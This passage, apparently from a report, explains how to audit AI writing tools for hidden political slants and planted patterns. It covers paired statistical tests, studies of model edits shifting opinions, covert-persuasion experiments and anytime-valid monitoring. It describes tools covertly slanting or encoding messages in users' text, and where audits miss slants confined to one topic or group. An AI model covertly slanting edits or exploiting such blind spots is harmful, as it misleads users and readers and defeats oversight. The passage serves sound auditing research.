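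Comparing each edited text with its own draft takes far less data than comparing it with unrelated drafts, because drafts differ from each other far more than edited texts differ from their originals. Suppose that the slant scores of drafts on a topic have a standard deviation of 0.25, and that edits add 0.02 on average with a standard deviation of 0.10. For an expected z-score of 5, an auditor would need 625 matched pairs, or about 8,400 edited texts and as many unrelated drafts.

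The average of β can still mislead if a few drafts or one form of request account for most of it. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for repeated measurements of the same thing. In ordinary notation it is

β = *a* + *b* × (original stance) + (effect of this draft) + (effect of this prompt) + error.

Each draft had 15 edited versions, five from each of three prompts. The draft term in the statistical model keeps these from being counted as 15 independent pieces of evidence. The prompt term likewise keeps the effects of a quirk in one prompt's wording from being counted as independent evidence.

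The first two numbers separate a slant from other kinds of change. If stance is coded as +1 for drafts in favour and −1 for drafts against, with equal numbers of each, a tool that adds 0.05 to every draft has *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0, which is a slant. A tool that pushes supporters up by 0.05 and opponents down by 0.05 makes both sound more extreme without favouring a side, so it has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.05.

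### Nine models and thirteen topics

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. Eight were open models and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers had the models improve Twitter posts on six topics, including feminism, atheism and Donald Trump. They also had them turn single-sentence arguments on eight topics, including gun control and the death penalty, into posts. Abortion was in both sets, so there were 13 topics in total. They instructed every model to keep the user's voice and meaning. LinkedIn offered a similar tool for improving posts for more than two years before withdrawing it.

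Five classifiers scored each text by comparing its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, with the average embeddings of human-written texts for and against the topic. Together they correctly identified the side taken in 87 per cent of the Twitter posts and 90 per cent of the arguments.

The main analysis kept only pairs in which the edited version stayed on the author's side, since few users would publish a post that contradicted them. Even so, Gemma 3 12B shifted opinion by a statistically significant amount on all six Twitter topics, against atheism and in favour of the other five. The other models and the drafting task produced broadly similar patterns, although a few combinations of model and topic showed no significant bias.

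The excluded pairs give a more vivid picture. These are the percentages of texts that ended up on the opposite side, according to the classifiers:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, for → against | Gemma 3 12B, against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna, for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4 | 56.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Gun control | 0.2 | 31.6 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
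| Death penalty | 21.8 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

The classifiers misjudge about 18 per cent of human-written posts on feminism, so some of these reversals are probably scoring errors. But errors equally likely in both directions could not produce 60.8 per cent one way and 0.4 per cent the other. In some reversals, the model seems to have misunderstood the post. One author mocked alarm about ice cracking in summer and added the tag "#climatechangehoax". A Ministral model returned an earnest post about thinning Arctic ice, tagged "#ClimateAction". Even if a slant comes from missed sarcasm and nobody planted it, it still moves the published text in one direction.

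An auditor has to test the editing itself, because a model's stated opinions don't reliably predict the bias in its edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.41 between the two, so stated opinions account for about 17 per cent of the variation in bias. For example, the models gave favourable opinions of atheism when asked but tended to edit posts against it.

### What the scores may miss

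Gemma made posts more favourable to both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, which is hard to explain as a party preference. More likely, the model makes most writing more upbeat, and upbeat writing resembles the texts that people labelled "in favour". This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma also pushed drafts against the death penalty, which a more upbeat tone would not do.

Tsirtsis and colleagues checked their scores by telling Gemma to hold views ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. As expected, the measured bias rose for Clinton and fell for Trump as the instruction became more liberal. This is good evidence that the classifiers respond to a real slant. It is weaker evidence that a score of zero means no slant, because any constant error caused by the model's polished style would appear under every instruction and leave the trend unchanged.

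Clarity causes a similar problem. A post about Christ becoming "a slave to the cross" scored 0.165 on atheism, and Gemma's longer version, which gave thanks for the gift of freedom, scored 0.052. Both texts are plainly Christian and the second only spells it out, yet the difference counts as bias against atheism. Honest editing often makes a position clearer, so an average shift of zero is not necessarily the right standard. The auditor needs to know how far an honest editor would have shifted the same drafts' scores. Another company's model is a doubtful reference, because the model families in this study had largely similar biases and comparing them would hide any bias they share.

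Human readers can catch changes that a for-or-against score leaves out. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in Britain to write paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the writer could edit the AI's version. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities without knowing that AI was involved.

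On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. They also made writers seem better educated and less angry. The changes were smaller when the model had the writer's full paragraph. Across 20 of the scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only a numerical rating of the writer's view, 6.0 when it was asked to "improve" the paragraph, and 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" it.

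Writers corrected little of this. They edited only 23 per cent of the AI paragraphs, although most disliked the idea of seeming more extreme. In a follow-up, an instruction to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference. Using a model trained on the readers' ratings to choose among several candidate paragraphs cut the added extremity by 55 per cent, but fewer writers then preferred the AI version to their own.

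### Edits that should leave the meaning alone

A user who asks for proofreading has the most reason to expect their argument to stay the same. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether models leave the argument unchanged, using 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised them after an expert's feedback. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, so they could compare the models' edits with the students' own revisions.

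The students' revisions changed the meaning slightly and in many different directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and mostly in the same direction. This pattern persisted when the models were told to make minimal edits or to correct only the grammar. With the minimal-edit instruction, the models' revisions still had 40 to 87 per cent more adjectives and 31 to 56 per cent fewer pronouns than the drafts.

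One student concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also dropped "perhaps" and added that America should wait until it could reap the cars' advantages.

The expert feedback may explain some of these results. It covered claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model told to fix only the grammar was also given advice to change the content. Feedback does not explain everything, though, because the edits changed the emotional tone even more without it. Another weakness is that the researchers measured meaning by comparing embeddings, and a shared shift in embeddings may reflect a shared style as much as a shared opinion. The altered conclusions are stronger evidence, but they are selected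 examples and cannot be used to estimate how often edits change a conclusion.

The choice of measure can affect the direction of the result. Abdulhai and colleagues counted emotional words and found that the models added 37 to 54 per cent more positive words and 24 to 38 per cent more negative ones. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) applied 57 measures to arguments that other models had improved, including essays from the same collection. Their sentiment classifier rated the English texts as more negative after editing. The two studies used different models as well as different measures, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Still, an auditor who tried several measures and reported the most striking result could find a slant in either direction.

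In a separate trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Essays by those who relied heavily on a model were 69 per cent more likely to stay neutral than essays by people without one. Participants chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. If the model did cause the neutrality, this effect is the opposite of the increase in extremity that Röttger and colleagues found. Testing *a* alone would detect neither effect, because the average stays the same whether both sides move towards the middle or away from it.

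### Small changes in certainty

A tool can also slant a text by making claims sound more or less certain. Changing "may" to "will" or "roughly" to "exactly" leaves the topic and the author's side unchanged, so a for-or-against score will hardly change. An auditor with thousands of pairs of original and edited texts would probably use a language model to look for such edits.

Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested how well models do this job. The study planted one change in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always". In one version, nothing else changed. In another, a model reworded everything around the altered sentence and kept that sentence word for word. Four models then judged whether each version preserved the meaning of the original. The correct answer was always no, but they often approved the altered text:

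| Judge | Only the planted change | Surroundings reworded | Reworded, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Among passages with a usable verdict for both versions, rewording raised the false approval rate by 23 to 60 percentage points. DeepSeek approved one passage while describing its shift from "often" to "always" as "minor". Having the judges use the checklist, which covered qualifications, frequency, scope and similar points, removed most of the errors.

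Kaliutau planted the changes, so these figures measure how well the checkers detect them, not how often editing tools alter certainty. The study also did not test whether the checklist makes judges reject sound paraphrases. An auditor who compares light and heavy edits using a judge without a checklist could wrongly conclude that a tool changes certainty less when it rewrites whole passages, because the judge misses more of the changes there.

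### Tracing a slant to one instruction

If auditors can see a tool's instructions, they can remove them one at a time and measure the slant after each removal. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this for "Explain this post", a feature on X in which the company's model, Grok, adds background to another user's post. The feature shapes what readers take from the post, although it does not edit it. X had published the prompt, so the researchers could run it themselves.

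They chose 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts and asked for an explanation of each one five times. Every explanation had three bullet points, which gave 1,170 claims in total. GPT-5.4 classified each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral. For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of the claims supported the author's position and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the author's position and 4 per cent opposed it.

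The researchers defined support bias as

P(claim is pro-life | post is pro-life) − P(claim is pro-choice | post is pro-choice).

A feature that agreed with both sides equally often would score zero. Grok scored 0.24 (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.38). A matching measure of how often it contradicted each side also leaned pro-life, but was much smaller, at 0.04.

One of the prompt's four guidelines was to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Adding it to the other three raised the support bias by 0.20, and without it neither bias was statistically significant. No other guideline increased both biases significantly. The guideline does not mention abortion, so someone who only read the prompt could not have confidently predicted this effect.

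The result depends on one model's judgement of the claims. Because the same model scored every version of the prompt, a constant error in its judgement would affect the difference of 0.20 less than the individual scores. The posts were from 2016 and covered one topic, so the audit does not show how Grok treats other subjects.

### How a small bias can grow in a network

A shift of a few hundredths in one post matters little by itself. It could matter more if readers adjust their own opinions in response and then write posts that pass through the same tool. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this with a standard model of social influence, in which each person's next opinion is

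*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = λ*x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ(*t*)).

Here *x*ᵢ(0) is person *i*'s starting opinion, and λ is stubbornness, the weight each person keeps on their starting opinion. *W*ᵢⱼ is how much attention *i* pays to person *j*, and each person's attention weights add up to 1. The function *f* represents the tool, which converts the opinion *j* holds into the opinion others read.

In the simplest case, *f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν, so the tool pulls every opinion part of the way towards a fixed point ν. Suppose the average opinion is 0.5, ν is 0.8 and *m* is 0.9. The tool then adds 0.03 to the average post. If λ is 0.3, people give 70 per cent of the weight to what they read, and the average opinion rises to 0.521 after one round. Their next posts start from this higher point and the tool raises them again, so the average rises to 0.534, then 0.543, and eventually settles at 0.557.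 The total shift is 0.057, nearly twice the 0.03 that the tool first added to the average post.

When everyone is equally stubborn and each person gives and receives the same total influence, the general result is

long-run shift = (1 − λ) ÷ [1 − *m*(1 − λ)] × one-off bias.

The shift stops growing because people keep returning to their original view. The less stubborn they are, the further it goes.

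The researchers also simulated a real Twitter network of about 81,000 accounts, in which 60 per cent of users passed every post on a topic through Gemma. They estimated Gemma's effect on opinions from the editing experiment. The average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias, which is an upper extreme. In the simple formula, a ratio that high requires people to place no more than about a tenth of the weight on their original view. The simulation also assumes that readers respond to an edited opinion exactly as they would to a sincere one, which only experiments with people can test.

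### Whether slanted help changes minds

In an early study, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested the next words whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue for one side, even when the writer was arguing for the other. Their posts and their answers to a later survey moved towards the assistant's side. Most participants did not notice its bias, according to AIhub's *writing with ai help can shift your opinions* (2023).

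*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) later found the same effect on other issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Suggestions had more influence when they appeared during writing than when they were shown as ordinary text. Warning people about the bias, before or afterwards, did not help. Scientific American reported that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text.

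*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they considered. A proofreading tool has less of this influence because the writer has already decided what to say.

A much longer experiment found a much smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a general-purpose chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one version quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

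| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect on the attitude scale was barely significant, and the single percentage point could easily have been chance. The effects were weak partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. Rarity was not the only reason, though, because Velez and colleagues estimated that even people who received the argument moved by only 0.068 standard deviations.

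An editing tool does not need to raise a topic, because the user's draft already contains one. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to that situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, and attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. This suggests that a slanted writing tool could affect its users more than the main result implies, at least on subjects they often write about. None of these experiments tested light edits to finished drafts over several weeks.

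A slanted edit also reaches the people who read the published text. In another follow-up, Röttger and colleagues showed nearly 8,000 people political paragraphs by humans and by AI. The AI versions moved readers' agreement by 1.4 points more on a 100-point scale. This advantage was 2.9 points where readers' perceptions of the AI version differed most from their perceptions of the writer's own, and it was not significant where they differed little. The measured differences included clarity and information as well as opinion, so better writing may account for much of the persuasion. Still, the result fits the paired audit's premise that a change readers barely perceive is unlikely to change their views much.

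Users of the covert chatbot rated it slightly more biased than users of the ordinary one rated theirs, and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company wanting a larger effect would have to make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, which would be easier to detect. They add that outside auditors could find covert persuasion by comparing a chatbot's answers to the same prompts over time.

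### Slants confined to one topic or group

The overall average can hide a slant completely. In the earlier example of "said" and "claimed", the rates of 60 and 40 per cent for the two parties average to 50 per cent, so an auditor will not detect the slant, however many documents they check, unless they measure each party's rate separately.

A slant on a single topic does leave a trace in the average, but a very faint one. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 before-and-after pairs, spread evenly over 20 topics and ten groups of users, and β has a standard deviation of 0.10. The tool adds 0.02 to drafts on one topic and nothing to the rest. Averaged over all topics, the shift is 0.02 ÷ 20 = 0.001, which equals the standard error. Now suppose the tool does this only for one of the ten groups. The expected z-scores are:

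| Pairs in the test | Number | Slant on one topic, all users | Slant on one topic, one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| The affected topic | 500 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| The affected topic and group | 50 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A stratified test, which examines each topic separately, easily finds the first slant but misses the second. If the auditor divides the data further, only 50 pairs remain in the relevant cell.

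More data can solve this, but the auditor may need a lot of it. If the slant affects every draft, 625 pairs are enough for an expected z-score of 5. If it could be confined to any one of 20 topics, the auditor needs 625 pairs from each topic, or 12,500 in total. Checking every combination of topic and group takes 125,000 pairs, and the auditor also has to raise the threshold for an alarm because there are now 200 tests.

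When a tool slants many topics in different directions, the auditor can square each topic's z-score before adding them up, so that opposite slants don't cancel. Suppose the tool adds 0.01 on ten of the topics and subtracts 0.01 on the other ten. The average is zero, and each z-score is only about 2.2 in size. But the 20 squares would add up to about 120, compared with about 20 for a tool with no slant, with a standard deviation of 6.3. The test shows that the tool treats topics differently, but finding which topics it slants and in which direction takes further work.

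An auditor who can send drafts to the tool can create rare combinations instead of waiting for them to turn up. The auditor can submit the same draft repeatedly, changing only the employer, country or political affiliation stated in the user profile. This keeps differences between drafts from affecting the comparison, and the auditor can collect as many pairs as needed for a suspected group. The method works only if the tool responds to the details in the test profiles. A tool that infers a user's politics from months of earlier documents might treat a new account as belonging to no group.

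## Chance patterns, false alarms and proof of intent

An auditor looking for a slant confined to one topic and one group of users may have to run 200 tests. An auditor with no particular pattern in mind may run thousands, and some will give strong results by chance. Even a pattern that remains significant after correcting for the number of tests may have arisen by accident in training, so the auditor needs further evidence to show that somebody planted it.

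### Searching ten thousand features

Suppose an auditor measures 10,000 features of a tool's edits, such as how often it chooses one synonym over another and how it uses each kind of comma. The auditor flags any result that would occur by chance once in 1,000 tests. Even if the tool has no hidden patterns, the auditor should expect 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 flags. If the features are independent, the chance of seeing no flags from such a tool is about 1 in 22,000.

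The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm to 5 per cent, it gives each of the 10,000 tests a limit of 0.05 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000005. The threshold is then a z-score of about 4.56 in either direction, compared with 1.96 for a single test.

A tool that picks one option 52 per cent of the time instead of 50 has an expected z-score of 0.04√*N* after *N* choices. Setting this equal to the threshold gives the number of choices at which the auditor has an even chance of detecting the shift:

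| Features tested | Threshold z-score | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 2,400 |
| 10,000 | 4.56 | 13,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.45 | 18,600 |

Searching a million features takes only about 43 per cent more data than searching 10,000, so a wide search is practical if the auditor counts every test. However, these figures count only choices involving the affected feature. If the tool chooses between "begin" and "start" once per document, the auditor needs 13,000 documents to observe 13,000 choices.

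The correction fails when the auditor leaves some decisions out of the count, such as which documents to exclude or which words to treat as synonyms. A dispute over the Book of Genesis shows how much such decisions can matter.

### The Bible code

In 1994 Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg claimed in the journal *Statistical Science* that the Hebrew text of Genesis encodes information about people who lived long after it was written. They looked for words spelled out by letters at equal intervals, such as every fiftieth letter. Any long text contains many such words. *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues, 1999) found "mail" close to "bombs" in the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber. The 1994 paper claimed more specifically that the names of famous rabbis appeared closer to their dates of birth or death than chance would explain.

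The three researchers took 32 rabbis from an encyclopedia and listed several names and titles for each. They measured how close the names were to the dates, then compared the result with a million random reassignments of dates to rabbis. They estimated the probability of a match this good by chance at 1 in 60,000, after a Bonferroni correction for the four statistics they used. The editor introduced the paper as a "challenging puzzle", and the Institute of Mathematical Statistics (1999) later explained that the journal had not meant to endorse it.

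McKay and colleagues traced the result to freedom in choosing the data. Rabbis are known by many nicknames, acronyms and spellings, and more than twice as many names were available as appeared on the list. The original researchers had also used three ways of writing a date and left out at least five others. The result depended heavily on a few items. Removing the four most helpful rabbis changed it from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30, and a single name out of 102 improved it by a factor of ten.

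To show that this freedom was enough to produce a "code", two of the critics made their own list for the same rabbis. They kept 83 of the original names, dropped 20 and added 29. The new list gave a significance level of one in a million in a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*, and nothing of interest in Genesis.

That demonstration did not prove that the original list was biased, so McKay and colleagues also made many small changes to the 1994 experiment. Most changes weakened the result. For example, eight ways of writing a date allow 255 combinations, and the combination used in the paper was the best on two of the critics' four measures. The critics did not try to explain how this bias had arisen. They also pointed out that one part of an experiment can appear tuned only because the researchers chose another part to suit it.

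The critics then asked an independent historian, Simcha Emanuel, to compile names without seeing the original lists. The best of the four statistics had a p-value of 0.233 for the same 32 rabbis and 0.404 for 26 new ones. In a third attempt, Emanuel followed the practices of an earlier list by the 1994 team, and the result was 0.254. After the critics pointed out some differences in style and Emanuel revised the names, the corrected figure was 0.066, which is still weak evidence of a hidden pattern.

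The 1994 team had taken a precaution against chance findings. They had begun with a different list of 34 rabbis, but the statistician Persi Diaconis asked for a test on fresh names, so they used the 32 rabbis as a new sample. The rules for picking the rabbis were fairly mechanical, but they left open which names to use for each one. McKay and colleagues concluded that the data had been fitted to the test.

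### Fixing the hypothesis before the test

An auditor should therefore search for patterns in one set of documents, write down a precise hypothesis, and test it on another set. The hypothesis has to specify the feature, the direction of the shift, the formula and the threshold. The auditor also has to settle in advance the choices that correspond to the rabbis' names, such as whether "alleged" counts as a form of "claimed", whether a draft about police budgets is political, and whether to include edits that the user rejected.

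The two sets should have different authors. Otherwise one prolific author's habits could create a pattern in the first set and seem to confirm it in the second. Someone who does not know the hypothesis should make any classification that needs judgement. The auditor can also repeat the whole search on edits from a trusted tool. If that search finds equally impressive patterns, the method is too flexible, as the *War and Peace* list showed for the Bible code.

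Splitting the data moderately increases the amount the auditor needs. Suppose the auditor screens 10,000 features at the 0.001 level and then retests the 11 or so that pass, with a Bonferroni correction for 11 tests. To have an even chance of catching the 52 per cent shift at both stages, the auditor needs about 9,200 choices in the first set and 7,200 in the second. The total of 16,400 is about a quarter more than the 13,000 needed without a split. But the second result remains valid even if the auditor made hundreds of uncounted decisions during the search.

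### Checking a live tool again and again

An auditor who monitors a tool in use will want to check for patterns every day. Each check is another chance for a false alarm, even if the auditor is testing only one hypothesis. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), a tester ran a test at five points along the way through 200 fair coin flips, using a 5 per cent threshold each time. At least one of the five tests gave a false alarm in 16.5 per cent of runs.

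Repeating a test after every new observation makes false alarms more likely. *Who Drifted* (2026) covers systems in which one language model grades the output of another. A standard z-test, repeated this way, raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the streams from one dataset and 67 per cent from another, although nothing had changed. If a z-test on a growing total is repeated for ever with a fixed threshold, it is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

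Anytime-valid tests correct this, and they are easiest to understand as a bet. The auditor starts with £1 and bets on every choice at odds that would be fair if the tool were honest. In the 52 per cent example, each A multiplies the money by 1.04 and each B by 0.96. An honest tool picks each option half the time, so the average multiplier is 1 and the auditor has no expected profit. A theorem called Ville's inequality shows that, if the tool is honest, the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The auditor can therefore check after every edit and raise the alarm at £20.

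More generally, the multiplier is an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing is wrong. Under the monitoring rule in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), the tester multiplies the e-values together and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) explain in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that the evidence stays valid no matter when or why the tester decides to stop or continue. In the coin-flip simulation, a test of this kind gave false alarms in 3.1 per cent of runs. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) applies the same method to watermarks, so a key holder can stop reading a text as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

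The money grows by about 0.0008 nats per choice against the 52 per cent tool, and reaching £20 takes 3.0 nats. The auditor needs about 3,700 choices on average, whereas a single test at a fixed time needs 2,400 for an even chance of detection. To search 10,000 features, the auditor would raise the threshold for each to £200,000 and need about 15,300 choices.

The size of the bet matters. If the tool picks A 51 per cent of the time, the same bet has almost no tendency to grow, and the auditor may wait indefinitely. To address this, the auditor can divide the £1 among bets suited to shifts of different sizes.

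A long unbiased period also makes a later change harder to detect, because the auditor usually loses money while the tool is unbiased. After 10,000 unbiased choices, the typical balance is about 0.03 pence. If an update then introduced the 52 per cent bias, the auditor would need around 13,700 further choices to reach £20. Opening a new bet with each major update avoids this delay. If the auditor allowed a 2.5 per cent risk of a false alarm on the new bet, the threshold would be £40, and reaching it would take about 4,600 choices.

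None of this protects against a wrong reference distribution or a change in the measuring instrument. If a language model scores the edits for slant, an update to that model can look like a change in the writing tool. To check for this, the auditor can periodically rescore a fixed set of old before-and-after pairs. If those scores move, the scoring model has changed.

### Real patterns that nobody planted

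In April 2025 the education company Rumi reported that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, left narrow no-break spaces in long answers. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (Nemecek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the characters looked like ordinary spaces and survived pasting into Google Docs, and that people took them for a hidden watermark. OpenAI told Rumi that they were a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning", which trains a model by rewarding good output. Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks* questioned this explanation, partly because the characters appeared systematically.

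But a learned habit can also be systematic. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion, *New ChatGPT Models Seem to Leave Watermarks on Text*, noticed that the published examples were in places such as "FY 2025" and "$8.7 billion", where a careful typesetter might use a no-break space to keep the two parts on one line. In the character watermarks that Nemecek and colleagues study, a secret key determines which characters to change, so a keyed mark would appear in some of these places and not in others, for no typographic reason. If the surrounding words always predict the special space, the space cannot carry a message, although it could still identify the text as the model's. The few published examples therefore fit OpenAI's explanation but do not prove it.

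The same character later appeared in GPT-5. A user named Patrik reported on OpenAI's forum that it had recently become frequent, even in old conversations that had never contained it, and asked whether this was intentional. An auditor monitoring the character would have seen a sudden, real change, but could not have determined from its timing whether it was intentional, because a model update can introduce a habit by accident as easily as by design.

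OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces another habit to its cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. The company later found that responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 per cent of all responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. In training, the reward meant to encourage this personality had usually given higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to responses without the personality, partly because OpenAI reused model-written text as training data. An outsider could easily have mistaken a strange word concentrated in one group of users for a code.

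People can also change how often a model's favourite words appear in published writing. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) gives the percentage of abstracts from the journal publisher MDPI that contained certain words:

| Word | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| crucial | 3.3 | 3.5 | 5.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
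| underscore | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| enhance | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 11.6 |
| thus | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in abstracts on the preprint server arXiv around April 2024, soon after researchers had publicly linked such words to ChatGPT. "Significant", a more common word that attracted less suspicion, kept rising. Geng and Trotta think authors were removing the conspicuous words. The decline began before the release of GPT-4o in May, which another group had proposed as the cause.

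Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026), in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*, looked for the same pattern in computer science abstracts from 2013 to 2025. They took the 100 words whose frequency had changed most in each of nine three-year windows. Style words whose use rose and then fell were much more common in the 2022–2025 window than in any earlier one, while the number of topic words with this pattern changed far less. They caution that the cause is uncertain, because newer models may use these words less.

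This drift quickly makes an auditor's reference distribution out of date. An auditor who used MDPI abstracts from 2022 as the reference would find "underscore" 25 times too common in 2025. A word's disappearance after a public report is also poor evidence that a vendor is hiding a pattern, since users may have deleted the word themselves. Before-and-after pairs avoid this problem if they record the tool's output before the user changes it.

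Other innocent patterns come from the customer. A user's style affects the tool's edits, which is another reason to run a trusted tool on the same drafts. An organisation may have set a house style that requires a comma before the last "and" in a list. The auditor can read that setting, or switch it off and see whether the pattern stops. A disclosed watermark also creates real patterns, which should stop if the vendor switches it off.

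### Evidence that someone meant it

Once a pattern is clearly real, a higher z-score is not evidence of intent, because an accident can produce a pattern as strong as a planted one. Suppose, with made-up figures, that accidental patterns outnumber planted ones by 1,000 to 1. Collecting enough data to raise the z-score from 5 to 10 leaves those odds unchanged. The auditor can change them only with an observation that is much more likely if someone planted the pattern than if it arose by accident. If half of planted patterns depend on the user's employer, but only one accidental pattern in 200 does, finding such a dependence reduces the odds against planting to 10 to 1.

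An edit that depends on an irrelevant fact is therefore useful evidence. The punctuation in Claude Code's date line depended on the user's time zone and server address, which have no bearing on how to write an apostrophe. An auditor can look for this by varying the user profile, as when searching for a slant aimed at one group. Some facts are more relevant than they seem. A user's country affects spelling, and an employer may suggest an industry's vocabulary. A sharp boundary is harder to explain innocently. For example, ordinary training is unlikely to make a tool change its commas for one named company and not for its closest competitors.

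Finding a receiver who benefits is weaker evidence of intent, because almost any slant helps somebody. An auditor who looks for a beneficiary only after finding a slant can choose among many candidates until one fits. The evidence is stronger if the auditor named the beneficiary before testing, and stronger still if that party can obtain the edited documents. For a hidden message, the auditor can fix a decoding rule on old documents and try it on new ones. If the rule recovers a 20-bit account number from a new document, the probability of a lucky guess is about one in a million. That figure assumes the draft did not contain the number in a form that could influence the edits.

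Code or instructions that produce the pattern are the most direct evidence of intent, as with the Claude Code markers. But an instruction can cause a pattern that its author did not foresee. The guideline that made Grok's explanations lean pro-life did not mention abortion, and the part of the Nerdy prompt that OpenAI published calls for playful language without mentioning goblins. To prove intent in such cases, the auditor would need internal records showing that someone expected the effect, or knew of it and chose to keep it.

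An auditor can look for the cause of a pattern by keeping the drafts fixed and replacing one component at a time, such as the system prompt, the user's settings, the model version or the software that formats the output. If the pattern disappears after a swap, the auditor has probably found part of its cause, but the pattern may still be unintended. Goblin mentions in one version of GPT-5.4 fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, yet nobody had planned the habit. A swap can also miss an earlier cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 because its training had begun before OpenAI understood the problem. A successful swap still narrows the inquiry into intent. If the pattern stops when the auditor removes a third-party plug-in, the next records to request are those of the plug-in's developer.

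## Removing the room for hidden patterns

An organisation can give the tool fewer free choices instead of testing for hidden patterns. This works even against a message that no test could find without the key, because the tool cannot hide anything in a choice it does not make. However, some of the choices taken away would have improved the writing.

### Confinement, wardens and reverse firewalls

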